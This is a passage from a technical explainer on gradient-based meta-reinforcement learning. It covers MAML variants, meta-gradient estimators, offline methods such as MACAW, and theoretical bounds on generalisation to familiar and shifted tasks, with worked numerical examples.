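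They also show that a more obvious fix, which builds a new surrogate loss from the gradient estimate and differentiates that, can fail. It goes wrong when the reward itself depends on the weights, as it does when training adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. In their toy case, the true second derivative is −4, but the rebuilt surrogate gives −2.

DiCE removes the bias but is noisy. Foerster and colleagues tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game whose derivatives they could compute exactly. With 100,000 samples, the estimated second derivatives had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. MAML's inner step on the cheetah uses only 20 episodes.

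The noise comes largely from the number of products in the estimate. For an episode of 200 steps, the exploration term contains 40,000 products of gradients, one for every pair of time steps. Rothfuss and colleagues' *low variance curvature* estimator keeps only the 200 products that pair a step with itself, along with the middle term of the meta-gradient. The products it drops measure how a change in the policy at one step alters the value of actions at other steps. Dropping them makes the estimate biased again, but under certain conditions the dropped part vanishes near a local optimum. In the lever example each episode has one step, so nothing is dropped and the estimate is unbiased.

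With plain gradient ascent as the outer optimiser for every method, the low-variance estimator beat DiCE, E-MAML and the original MAML estimate in their experiments, despite its bias. DiCE learned slowly, and the relative standard deviation of its meta-gradient was 60% higher than the low-variance estimator's, averaged over three locomotion problems. MAML and E-MAML did about equally well on those problems, which fits the idea that exploration credit matters little when every step of an episode reveals the task. Some curves average only three random seeds, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

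The complete method, Proximal Meta-Policy Search (ProMP), adds an outer loop based on PPO, a relative of TRPO that needs only first derivatives. This outer loop clips the gain from large changes in the adapted policy's action probabilities and penalises changes in the initial policy, so that several outer steps can reuse the same episodes. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) instead let DiCE-style estimators use a learned value function, so that the choice of value estimate determines the balance between bias and noise.

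### Exploring in the wrong places

Rothfuss and colleagues show exploration most clearly in a task set on a flat square, where the agent gets a reward only near one corner, which varies by task. They allowed three inner steps. The agent trained with the original MAML code never learned to search and failed the task. E-MAML produced long, random paths, and its adapted policy narrowly missed the target. With the low-variance estimator, the initial policy visited all four corners in a regular pattern, and the adapted policy went to the rewarded one.

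*ES-MAML* (2019) gets this behaviour without policy gradients. It uses evolution strategies, which perturb the weights at random and compare the scores, so it never estimates a second derivative. With 20 episodes for adaptation, the basic version found the right corner without a special exploration term.

These successes are on tasks like the training tasks, and exploration can also overfit. A common argument for MAML is that its worst case is mild. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (2018), which builds a method for learned exploration on top of MAML, states that on an out-of-distribution task MAML reverts to conventional policy gradients and so does about as well as learning from scratch. Rothfuss and colleagues say much the same.

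The four corners are a counterexample. Suppose the reward in a new task lies well outside the square. An initial policy that reliably visits the corners gets zero reward in every episode, so every term in the policy gradient is zero and the weights never change. A random policy would have some chance of finding the reward. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2020) more carefully defines the property that the argument relies on, calling an algorithm *consistent* if, given enough diverse data, adaptation can find a good policy for any test task, whatever the training tasks were. Gradient descent meets that definition, but whether the data are diverse depends on the initial policy.

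### Why value functions adapt slowly

Finn and colleagues' algorithm includes a value estimate, the baseline b in the policy gradient. It is a linear function that they fitted from scratch for every task in every round. The outer loop does not update it, so only the policy has a learned initialisation. This does little harm, since a poor baseline makes the policy gradient noisier without changing its average.

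A value network whose initial estimates are nearly right could give a better baseline from a few episodes. Some methods choose actions directly from a *Q-network*, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-networks can also learn from old episodes, so a second gradient step does not require new ones.

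The obstacle to adapting value functions is that they are usually trained by *temporal-difference* learning, which moves the value of a state towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is called *bootstrapping* because the target contains the learner's own estimate. The alternative is a *Monte Carlo* target, the return the agent observed from that state onwards.

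A task with one state shows the difference between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo updates. Its only action leads back to the same state and gives a reward of 1 each time, so with γ = 0.99 the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose the value estimate starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The temporal-difference target is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so one step moves the estimate to 0.5 and leaves 99.5% of the error. The Monte Carlo target is the observed return of 100, so one step moves the estimate to 50 and leaves 50% of the error.

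| Gradient steps | Error left, temporal difference | Error left, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 0.1% |

For a single state that leads back to itself, temporal-difference learning with a step size of 0.5 and γ = 0.99 needs 139 steps to halve the error. The target moves with the estimate, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × (1 − γ). Learning is also slow in a long corridor where the only reward is at the end. If every state has its own entry in a table, each update passes information about the reward back by only one state. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make thousands of updates, but MAML's inner loop makes between one and five.

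A larger step size would not fix this in every state. A step size of 100 would reach the right value at once in the looping task, but it would multiply the error by −99 in a state where the episode ends immediately.

### MAML and Reptile on a Q-network

In MAML with a Q-network, the inner loop takes a few temporal-difference steps on data from one task, and the outer loop differentiates the remaining error. With Reptile, the training steps on each task are ordinary Q-learning.

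The looping state can illustrate what such an initialisation would learn. Suppose a second training task looks identical at the start but pays 1 and then ends, so its true value is 1. With a single action, Q and V are the same, and one number has to serve as the starting estimate for both tasks. The inner loop takes five temporal-difference steps with step size 0.5. Joint training settles at about 2 and Reptile at 3.5, because learning on the looping task is so slow that it barely affects the initialisation. MAML settles at about 91, close to the looping task's true value. This is a sensible starting point because five steps could not reach that value from a low estimate.

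MAML does far better on these two tasks. Its error after adaptation is 9 on the looping task and 3 on the other, while Reptile's error on the looping task is 94. But MAML has stored the looping task's value in the initialisation, and the five steps remove only 2.5% of the remaining error. On a new looping task that pays 3 per step and has a value of 300, MAML's error is 209 before adaptation and 204 after. With Monte Carlo targets, adaptation is equally fast on both training tasks, all three methods settle on an initial value of 50.5, and five steps reduce the error on the new task from about 250 to 8.

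A real network shares its weights between states, so the numbers would differ, but the general point should still hold. When the inner loop barely changes the estimate, the outer loop can improve its score only by building the training tasks' answers into the starting weights, which is close to memorisation overfitting.

### MACAW

Mitchell and colleagues designed MACAW (meta actor-critic with advantage weighting) to address this problem. It learns one initialisation for a value network and another for a policy, entirely from recorded data. Because the agent learns *offline*, without interacting with the training tasks, researchers also don't need to decide how the initial policy should explore during training.

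For each task, MACAW first takes a gradient step on the value network, using the squared difference between its predictions and the recorded Monte Carlo returns. This is regression, so MAML applies to it as it does to curve fitting. The policy step then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp((R − V)/T), where R is the recorded return, V the adapted value network's estimate and T a constant. Actions that did better than expected therefore get larger weights. The outer loop evaluates both networks on a separate batch of recordings from the same task.

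That policy step loses information about the task when the inner loop is short. For a policy that outputs an average action, the gradient is proportional to the weight times the distance between the recorded action and the current output. An excellent action one unit away with weight 2 therefore gives the same gradient as a mediocre action two units away with weight 1. Mitchell and colleagues fix this with a second output that predicts how much better than expected each action was. The prediction error enters the inner loss, but the agent never uses the prediction to choose actions. They also replace the ordinary layers with ones in which a single gradient step can change the weights in more ways.

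The experiments used simulated running robots with varying speeds, directions or physical parameters, with a fixed set of training tasks and held-out tasks for testing. When the cheetah's target speed varied, MACAW's average return was −121.6 after adapting to 256 recorded time steps and −64.0 after 10,000 further steps of interaction with the environment. An offline version of PEARL, which infers a task variable, scored −273.6 and −301.8 at the same two points. Pretraining on all the training tasks followed by 20 steps of fine-tuning made progress on the cheetah but adapted poorly on the harder robots. With only three training speeds, MACAW still found a reasonable solution, but PEARL and fine-tuning did not.

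Online training did not always improve MACAW's return. On a walking robot whose physical parameters varied, the return fell from 324.9 to 286.0 after 10,000 online steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that changes in dynamics are harder to adapt to than changes in reward.

It is harder to judge how much of the advantage comes from the Monte Carlo targets. The fine-tuning baseline also used them but did worse than MACAW on the harder robots, so they are not sufficient. PEARL bootstraps instead, but it differs from MACAW in many other ways, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute its failure mainly to errors in estimating the value of actions absent from the recordings. Their ablations remove the second policy output or the special layers but keep the Monte Carlo targets. The second output mattered most when the adaptation data came from a poor or random policy, since the agent could simply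 imitate a nearly optimal one.

Monte Carlo targets also have drawbacks. In the looping task with γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 steps to observe 99% of the return, so a 200-step episode would underestimate it. The recorded return reflects the policy that collected the data, which may be bad, whereas Q-learning can in principle estimate the value of a better policy than any in the data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that using Monte Carlo targets may limit final performance when fine-tuning continues for a long time. MACAW also does not learn how to explore, so on a new task it depends on data that has already been collected.

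## What is proved for tasks like the training tasks

Even an exact meta-gradient improves the initialisation only for the tasks and data used in the outer loop. A theorem about later performance can address three questions: whether the outer loop converges to a good initialisation for the training tasks, whether the learner adapts well from new data if one of those tasks comes up again, and whether it adapts well to a new task from the same distribution.

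Theorems also differ in how they measure error. Most compare the learned initialisation with the best possible single initialisation. In the two-task example with one weight, MAML converges to that initialisation, so its error on this measure is zero, but one gradient step from it does not reach the best weight for either task. A stricter measure compares the adapted policy with the optimal policy for each task.

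### Algorithmic stability

The sharpest result on new data from a training task relies on *algorithmic stability*. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the model it produces. More precisely, it is *uniformly stable* if replacing any one example changes the loss at any test point by at most some constant.

That constant also limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. Take a training example z₁ and a new example z, and train a second model with z in place of z₁. The second model has never seen z₁, so its loss on z₁ is a test loss, while the first model's loss on z₁ is a training loss. Stability keeps the difference between these losses within the constant, so on average the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most that amount.

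A learner uses the average of n numbers between 0 and 1 as its estimate, and its loss is half the squared error. Replacing one number moves the estimate by at most 1/n, which changes the loss at any point between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. The expected test loss is therefore within 1/n of the expected training loss.

In MAML, the loss after adaptation depends on K adaptation examples and on the example that tests the adapted weights. In their 2021 analysis of supervised learning, Fallah and colleagues therefore replace K adaptation examples and one evaluation example from a single task. An earlier analysis replaced a task's whole data set and, for strongly convex losses, gave a bound that shrinks with the number of tasks but does not depend on the number of examples in each.

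### A training task met again

The 2021 analysis assumes m training tasks, each with n stored examples for the inner step and another n for evaluating the adapted weights. At test time one of the m tasks comes up again, and the learner takes one gradient step on K new examples from it. If the outer loop has run long enough, the expected loss exceeds that of the best initialisation by at most a constant times

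G²(1 + αLK) / (m n μ)

Here α is the inner step size, G is the steepest slope the loss can have, and L and μ are upper and lower limits on its curvature, where μ must be positive.

Doubling either m or n halves the bound, so the bound is the same for 40 tasks with 100 examples each as for 80 tasks with 50 each. More tasks help even when the test task is one of the training tasks, because the data from all the tasks together determine a single initialisation. Training "long enough" means taking a number of outer steps roughly proportional to mnL/μ, so more data requires more training.

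The bound grows with K, which looks odd. With αL at 0.5, the largest value the theorem allows, raising K from 1 to 10 raises the factor (1 + αLK) from 1.5 to 6. The bound measures only the shortfall from the best initialisation for that K, so its growth does not mean that extra adaptation data make the adapted model worse. Fallah and colleagues say the bound is tight when K is small but not when it is large, and they give a second version in which the part that depends on K stops growing.

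The factor 1/(mn) appears because training rarely draws a replaced example. The proof compares two copies of the outer loop that make the same random choices, one on the original data and one on the altered data. Because the loss is strongly convex, every outer step pulls the two sets of weights together by a fraction of about βμ/8 of their distance, where β is the outer step size. They move apart only when a step draws a replaced example, and the average push per step is proportional to βG(1 + αLK)/(mn). The two effects balance at a distance of order G(1 + αLK)/(mnμ). Multiplying this distance by the slope G converts it to a difference in loss.

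Fallah and colleagues checked the pattern on linear regression tasks with ten inputs, five adaptation examples and α = 0.1. When the test task was one of the training tasks, the test error fell as the number of tasks m or the number of examples per task n grew. When it was new but similar to the training tasks, more examples per task helped little, but more tasks still reduced the error. Their separate bound for unseen tasks includes a term for the distance between the new task's data distribution and those of the training tasks, and this term does not shrink as n grows.

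### Which assumptions a neural policy breaks

The 1/(mn) bound assumes:

- supervised learning, with examples that do not depend on the model
- a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature is at least μ > 0 everywhere
- limits on the loss's slope and curvature, and on how fast the curvature changes
- an inner step α no larger than 1/(2L) or μ/(8ρG), where ρ is the limit on how fast the curvature changes.

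Strong convexity fails even for the one-weight policy that chooses between two levers, because the loss has negative curvature whenever the policy pulls the rewarded lever less than half the time. It also fails for larger networks because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the behaviour, so a network has many equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one. Without a positive μ, the limit on α leaves no usable inner step. ReLU networks also violate the curvature limit, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on.

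A policy also violates the assumption about data, since its episodes change whenever its weights change. The role of n differs too, because in a simulator the agent can run new episodes on its training tasks in every round, so the number of distinct tasks is usually the tighter constraint. A fixed supply of data per task matters more for offline methods such as MACAW.

Fallah and colleagues doubt that the stability argument can be repaired for non-convex losses. Known versions for such losses need the outer step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps. Reaching a gradient of size ε can then take on the order of exp(1/ε²) steps, compared with 1/ε² for a constant step size. With every constant set to 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁴³ steps instead of 100.

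### Convergence for policies

Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020) gave the first convergence guarantee for MAML-style reinforcement learning in *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, SG-MRL, optimises the return after an inner step on a sampled batch of episodes. The gradient of this objective contains the same kind of exploration term as in E-MAML.

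The paper also identifies a bias in the original method that correct second derivatives would not remove. MAML's formula uses the gradient at the point an exact inner step would reach, but the algorithm evaluates it after a noisy step. If noise sends a weight x to 1 or 3 with equal probability, the average of x² is 5, while its value at the average weight is 4. Similarly, if the gradient is a curved function of the weights, its average over noisy steps generally differs from its value after the exact step. SG-MRL avoids this bias by making the noisy step part of the objective.

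SG-MRL reaches a point where the expected size of the meta-gradient is at most ε, using a number of gradient evaluations of order 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes about sixteen times as many evaluations, whether the outer loop takes a few steps on large batches or many steps on small ones. The proof needs bounded rewards, a smooth policy and a very small inner step size α. With 200-step episodes, γ = 0.99 and the bounds on the rewards and on the policy's derivatives all set to 1, α must be below about 0.0000005, whereas Finn and colleagues used 0.1 on the cheetah. With such a small α, MAML is almost the same as joint training, so the theorem does not cover the settings in which MAML is useful. The smoothness constant also grows exponentially with the number of inner steps, which forces a smaller outer step.

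A small meta-gradient does not guarantee a good initialisation either. If the lever policy pulls the rewarded lever once in 1,000 episodes, its meta-gradient with an exact inner step is only about 0.1, but its average reward is only 0.1 out of a possible 100.

Fallah and colleagues tested first-order versions of SG-MRL and MAML, to which the theorem does not apply. On a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards or backwards, SG-MRL scored 580 after one inner step and MAML scored 466, over four random seeds. When the target speed varied instead, their scores were nearly equal, at −91.7 and −92.9 respectively. With three inner steps, MAML scored slightly higher on the target-speed tasks.

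Wang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Optimality of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, asked when a point with a small meta-gradient must be close to the best initialisation. Their inner step is a variant of PPO instead of MAML's gradient step. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's value under the initial policy and η sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. They show that the shortfall from the best initialisation is at most

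R·ε + C·(approximation error)

The approximation error measures how closely the model, with weights of size at most R, can reproduce a particular function that the proof constructs from the training tasks. A larger R reduces this error but increases the first term. For wide two-layer networks there is a third term, which is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving it requires a network 16 times as wide.

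This improves on a bare convergence result because it covers non-convex objectives, but its conditions are demanding. The constant C stays small only if the training tasks lead the agent through similar states, and the analysis assumes the exact action values are known. It also treats a wide network as nearly linear around its random starting weights, which leaves little room for learning new features. The theorem does not rule out the lever policy that almost never finds the reward, because the function to be approximated there is very large and R would have to be large too. The objective is the average return on the sampled training tasks, so the theorem concerns convergence and does not cover new tasks.

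### How close to each task's optimum?

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (Xu and Zhu, 2024) uses the stricter comparison with each task's own optimal policy. Its learner collects episodes once with the initial policy, then takes many optimisation steps on that batch to maximise an estimate of the return minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the squared distance from the initial policy and works like the one in the quadratic example.

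For policies with a separate entry for every state and action, Xu and Zhu prove that the average gap to the optimal policies is at most

h(C₁/T + C₂/√T) + [2(1 + γ)A / ((1 − γ)²ν)] · Var

T is the number of outer steps, each on a newly drawn task. A is the largest amount by which any action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and ν is the smallest share of time the agent spends in any state. *Var* is the average squared distance between the tasks' optimal policies and the single policy closest to all of them. The function h converts a small meta-gradient into a small shortfall from the best initialisation. Xu and Zhu assume that h exists, citing earlier work for a sufficient condition, so their theorem assumes much of what is in doubt for neural networks. A similar theorem covers smooth function approximators.

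More training shrinks only the part inside h. The Var part remains because one round of adaptation may not be enough to reach optimal policies that lie far apart. Var is zero if all the tasks share an optimal policy, but then adaptation is unnecessary.

The lever problem shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the left lever gives a reward of 1 in one task while the right lever does in the other. The best initial policy pulls each lever half the time. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the squared distance, Var is ln 2, or 0.69. For one-step episodes with a single state, the bracket equals 2, so the bound is 1.39 even after perfect training, although the gap can never exceed 1. With the theorem's penalty, the adapted policy pulls the correct lever 62% of the time, so the true gap is 0.38. In a problem with 100 states and γ = 0.99, the bracket is at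 least 4 million when A = 1. The bound then falls below the largest possible return of 100 only if Var is under about 0.000025.

MAML's single gradient step approximates this framework by replacing the estimated return with a linear approximation and measuring distance between weights instead of between action probabilities. The theorems are about solving the penalised problem fully, so their practical value for MAML is mostly the qualitative finding that adaptation works better when the optimal policies are close together.

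### How many training tasks are enough?

If every round of the outer loop draws new tasks, the training objective is the average over the whole task distribution. Fallah and colleagues' convergence result and Xu and Zhu's theorem both assume this, so they apply to new tasks from that distribution without a separate argument. The cheetah task nearly meets this assumption, since 500 rounds of 40 newly drawn speeds would cover 20,000 speeds, but Meta-World cannot, because it has only 45 kinds of training job. When the outer loop reuses a fixed set of m tasks, we also need to know how much worse performance is on new ones.

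*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) addresses this question by applying stability to whole tasks. It studies an ideal learner that starts with a probability distribution over possible tasks and chooses the policy with the best expected return as evidence arrives. This way of adapting is closer to context-based adaptation than to MAML's gradient steps.

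The objective in a Markov decision process is not convex, so the usual argument that training pulls two sets of weights together doesn't apply. Tamar and colleagues add a regulariser to the objective and prove *quadratic growth*, which means that the objective worsens at least in proportion to the squared distance from the optimum. This is enough for stability. Suppose moving a distance d from the optimum worsens the objective by at least cd², and replacing one of m tasks can offset at most ℓd/m of that loss. The optimum can then move by at most ℓ/(cm), which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A stronger regulariser raises c, but it also pulls the policy away from the one that would earn the most reward.

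Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2022 paper by Rimon and colleagues as another analysis of fresh tasks from the training distribution. Liu's own bound is broad enough to include MAML-style learners. When the test tasks come from the training distribution and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is at most

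√(2 I(θ; M) / (m(1 − γ)²)) + √(2 Σᵢ I(φᵢ; Mᵢ | θ) / (m(1 − γ)²))

M is the set of training tasks, Mᵢ is task i, and φᵢ is the weights adapted to task i. I is *mutual information*, the amount of information one quantity contains about another. The left-hand term measures how much information the initialisation contains about the particular training tasks, which is one way to measure memorisation. This term shrinks as m grows. The right-hand term is the average amount of information that the adapted weights contain about their own task, and it does not shrink as m grows.

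That right-hand term makes the bound weak for any learner that adapts well. If the adapted weights show which of two equally likely tasks the agent faces, they carry ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information. With γ = 0.99, the term is then about 118, more than the largest possible return of 100. The term is zero for a learner that never adapts, however badly it performs.

Liu also derives a version of the bound for policy gradients in which the learner adds random noise to every inner and outer step. More noise lowers the bound because it hides information about the tasks, but it also makes adaptation less accurate. Longer training never lowers the bound, since every update adds a term that is zero or positive.

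None of these results gives a usable figure for how many training tasks a neural policy trained with MAML needs. It is more practical to train the policy first and then measure its performance on a sample of new tasks. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies trained with any algorithm. The user chooses a required return, and the method gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy will reach it on the next task from the same distribution.

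If researchers could measure the return on each task exactly, and a policy reached the required return on all 250 sampled tasks, they could be 99% confident that it would do so on at least 98.2% of tasks in the distribution. With 40 sampled tasks, the figure would be 89%. In practice, each return is estimated from a limited number of episodes, so Schnitzer and colleagues first compute a cautious lower limit for every task and then combine the limits. In a small grid world where the chance of slipping varied by task, 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each gave a guarantee close to the true probability.

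The number of tasks needed depends on the confidence required, not on the size of the state space or the network. For a MAML policy, one run would have to include the exploratory episodes and the inner step as well as the final episode. The sampled tasks must also be separate from the training tasks, because an overfitted policy would pass a test on the tasks it was trained on.

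## What is proved for tasks unlike the training tasks

The guarantees discussed so far all assume that test tasks come from the training distribution, so they don't cover a cheetah that trained at speeds up to 2 and then has to run at 3. For such tasks, some theorists bound the drop in performance using the distance between the new task and the training tasks, but these bounds are uninformative for all but very small shifts. Others argue that MAML's inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, so it will eventually learn any task. This argument holds up better, but it requires smaller steps and far more data than fast adaptation is supposed to need.

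### Overlap between data sets

Fallah and colleagues give a bound for new tasks in their 2021 analysis of supervised learning. They measure the distance between two tasks by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two data distributions assign to the same event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time are 0.2 apart. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

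Let F be the average loss on the training tasks after one inner step, and F_new the same loss on the new task. For any initialisation,

|F_new − F| ≤ 4αG² · (average distance to the training tasks) + (M + 2αG²) · (distance to their mixture)

As before, α is the inner step size and G is the steepest slope of the loss. M is the largest loss before adaptation. The mixture is the distribution you get by picking a training task at random for each example.

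The first term covers the adaptation data. Fallah and colleagues pair each of the K adaptation examples from the new task with one from a training task, so that the two examples are identical as often as possible. If the tasks are a distance d apart, a pair differs with probability d. Each differing pair changes the average gradient by at most 2G/K, and so moves the adapted weights by at most 2αG/K. On average dK pairs differ, and the loss has a slope of at most 2G, so the average change in the loss is at most 4αG²d, regardless of K.

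The pairing keeps the bound from growing with K. Suppose d is 0.1 and K is 10. If the proof treated the ten adaptation examples and the one evaluation example as a single draw, it would have to allow for a difference in at least one of the 11 pairs, which happens 69% of the time.

The second term covers the example used to test the adapted weights. The loss on this example lies between 0 and M + 2αG², because the inner step can raise a loss by at most 2αG². Drawing the example from a different distribution therefore changes its expected loss by at most M + 2αG² times the distance between the two distributions.

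If the new task's data do not overlap with the training data, both distances are 1 and the bound is M + 6αG². This is more than the largest possible loss, even after allowing for the inner step, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case.

The bound becomes uninformative well before that point. In the earlier example of a learner that estimates numbers between 0 and 1, with half the squared error as its loss, G is 1 and M is 0.5. With α = 0.25, both coefficients equal 1, so the bound is the sum of the two distances. The loss cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound gives no information once each distance reaches 0.25.

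Overlap is also a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose the learner trains on numbers spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and the new task's numbers lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The ranges don't overlap, so the bound is 2. But if the learner starts with an estimate of 0.45, one step on plenty of data moves the estimate to 0.475, and the loss on the new task is only about 0.003 higher than on the training task.

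The theorem holds for every initialisation, so it gives no reason to expect MAML's initialisation to transfer better than one from joint training. When Fallah and colleagues compare the learned initialisation with the best one for the new task, the bound doubles, because each may perform differently on the new task. They note that someone who knows something about the test task could give more weight to similar training tasks. With two training tasks at distances 0.1 and 1 from the test task, equal weights give an average distance of 0.55, and 90% weight on the nearer one gives 0.19.

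The theorem assumes strong convexity, but its proof uses only the limits on the loss and its slope and curvature. The main obstacle to applying the theorem to neural policies is instead the assumption, already discussed, that a task's data do not depend on the model.

Total variation is also hard to compute, because nobody knows the full data distribution of a realistic task. For image classification, Hu, Chang and colleagues (*Task Attribute Distance for Few-Shot Learning*, 2024) compare classes by attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wings, instead of by images. If two kinds of bird always differ in one of four attributes and agree in the rest, they are 0.25 apart, even if no photograph could belong to both kinds. They compute the distance between two tasks by matching the tasks' classes as closely as possible. They prove an error bound for new tasks based on this distance, and on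 three benchmarks the accuracy of various methods fell roughly linearly as the distance grew.

A measure like this needs a list of attributes that the old and new tasks share. For parametric variation in reinforcement learning, these might be a target speed or a limb's weight. It is much less clear which attributes pushing a puck and opening a drawer would share.

### Liu's bound for changed environments

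The closest equivalent for reinforcement learning is Liu's 2026 analysis. A change of distribution adds a third term to the two already described, for dependence on the training tasks and for adaptation:

√(2 D(P‖Q)) / (1 − γ)

P is the distribution of training tasks and Q is the distribution of test tasks. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(P/Q) over tasks drawn from P, in nats. It is zero when P and Q are the same. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is again about 100.

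The table shows how large a drop in return this term alone allows. For scale, it also gives the bias of a coin that is equally far from a fair coin.

| Divergence (nats) | A fair coin compared with one that lands heads | Drop in return allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 53.5% of the time | 7 |
| 0.01 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 100 |

Once the divergence reaches half a nat, the bound guarantees nothing. The divergence is also not symmetric, and in the direction that Liu's proof uses, it is infinite if the training distribution produces tasks that the test distribution never does. Suppose the cheetah trains at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 2, with its rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the test speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the ratio of training density to test density, P/Q, is 1.5 at every training speed, so the divergence is 0.41 nats and the term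 allows a drop of 90. If the test speeds lie between 2 and 3, the divergence is infinite. It is also infinite if they lie between 0 and 1, even though the cheetah has trained on that whole range.

Liu then splits the divergence into parts. For this step Liu compares the episodes from one training environment with those from one test environment, instead of comparing two distributions over tasks. With H steps per episode,

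D ≤ D(starting states) + H · max [D(next state) + D(reward)]

where the maximum is over all states and actions. Liu contrasts this with a 2021 analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues, which uses a single total variation distance for the whole environment. The split shows which part of the environment causes the trouble. When only the cheetah's target speed changes, the terms for starting states and dynamics are zero, and only the reward counts.

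Because the split introduces a factor of H, small per-step divergences can make the bound large. Over 200 steps, a divergence of 0.0025 nats per step adds up to 0.5. Changing an action's success rate from 50% to 53.5% could therefore be enough to make the bound vacuous. The maximum also includes states that no sensible policy would visit.

Deterministic environments are even worse because the divergence can be infinite. For example, a cheetah running at speed 1 gets a reward of −1 when the target speed is 2 and −2 when it is 3, so neither environment ever produces the other's reward in that state. Making a limb slightly heavier in a simulator without random noise also makes the divergence infinite, because the next state is then always slightly different.

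Liu's constant can be tightened. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, would halve the shift term, so the bound would stop giving any guarantee at 2 nats instead of 0.5. Over 200 steps, 2 nats is 0.01 nats per step, the difference between a 50% and a 57% chance of success.

**Training on many tasks, testing on a few.** Liu has a separate *subtask* theorem for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and face only some of them later, which avoids the infinite divergence. The training tasks come in pairs, and a coin toss selects one from each pair for training. The bound is proportional to

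(1/k) Σᵢ √Iᵢ

Here k is the number of training tasks that match the target, and Iᵢ measures how much the difference in performance between the two tasks in pair i reveals about the coin toss. The sum runs over all pairs, but k counts only the relevant tasks. Liu concludes that adding weakly related training tasks has limited benefit and may make the bound worse.

The second half of that warning looks too strong for unrelated tasks. Liu's definition counts a task's performance only if the task matches the target, so a pair with no matching task adds zero to the sum. Unrelated tasks can therefore affect the bound only by changing the initialisation, which may help or hurt. The theorem supports the weaker claim that adding them does not guarantee a gain. It also does not cover the cheetah at speed 3, because the target tasks must be ones that the training distribution can produce.

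Liu's version of the bound for gradient-based learners that add noise to every update has the same shift term, so the noise doesn't reduce the part of the bound that comes from a changed environment.

The remaining terms are very large for a neural policy. Each inner step adds ln(1 + v) per weight to each task's adaptation term, where v is the variance of the update from random sampling divided by the variance of the added noise. This formula assumes that the weights' updates vary independently. For a policy with 10,000 weights, 500 outer steps with one inner step each, and v = 1, the total is about 3.5 million nats per task. That allows a drop in return of about 186,000 when the largest possible return is 100. Reducing the allowed drop to 100 would require noise with about five million times the variance of the updates, which would leave little of the learning signal.

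### The consistency argument

Since the bounds are so weak, the usual argument for MAML on unfamiliar tasks relies on its inner loop. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard argument. The inner step is ordinary gradient descent, so the model should improve on any task if the loss is smooth enough, although it will adapt faster to familiar tasks. A context-based method such as RL² has no such assurance because its weights stay fixed during adaptation.

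Mitchell and colleagues call this property consistency. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) follow the convention of classing MAML as consistent and RL² as inconsistent, but they point out that calling MAML consistent assumes unlimited data and policy gradients that succeed from any starting weights. They also note that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically lack a proof of consistency.

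Even in supervised learning, the argument depends on the step size. If the curvature of the loss is at most L, one gradient step of size α lowers the loss by at least α(1 − αL/2) times the squared length of the gradient. This guarantees an improvement only when α is below 2/L. Researchers choose α to suit the training tasks, but the loss on a new task may have higher curvature, which could put α above that limit.

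In the quadratic example from the explanation of MAML's training, the two training tasks have curvature a = 1 and a = 3, and the inner step size is α = 0.25. Each step multiplies the loss by (1 − αa)². For a new task with a = 9, that factor is (−1.25)², or about 1.56, because the step overshoots the best weight and lands farther away on the other side. If the new task's best weight is c = 2, adaptation from MAML's initialisation at θ = 1 raises the loss from 4.5 to 7.0 after one step and to about 42 after five. With this step size, gradient steps reduce the loss only when a is below 8.

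Faster adaptation on the training tasks can narrow that range. With a step size of 0.5, each update would halve the distance to the best weight on both training tasks, and no other single step size has a better worst-case rate on the two. But adaptation would then diverge on any task with a above 4.

Someone who sees the loss rise can lower the step size α and continue, and gradient descent with a small enough step will improve on any of these tasks. However, a smaller step can slow adaptation. The next table shows how much of the initial loss is left after five steps.

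| Curvature a of the new task | Loss left with α = 0.25 | Loss left with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 95% |
| 1 (training task) | 5.6% | 60% |
| 3 (training task) | about 0% | 20% |
| 9 | 931% | 0.25% |

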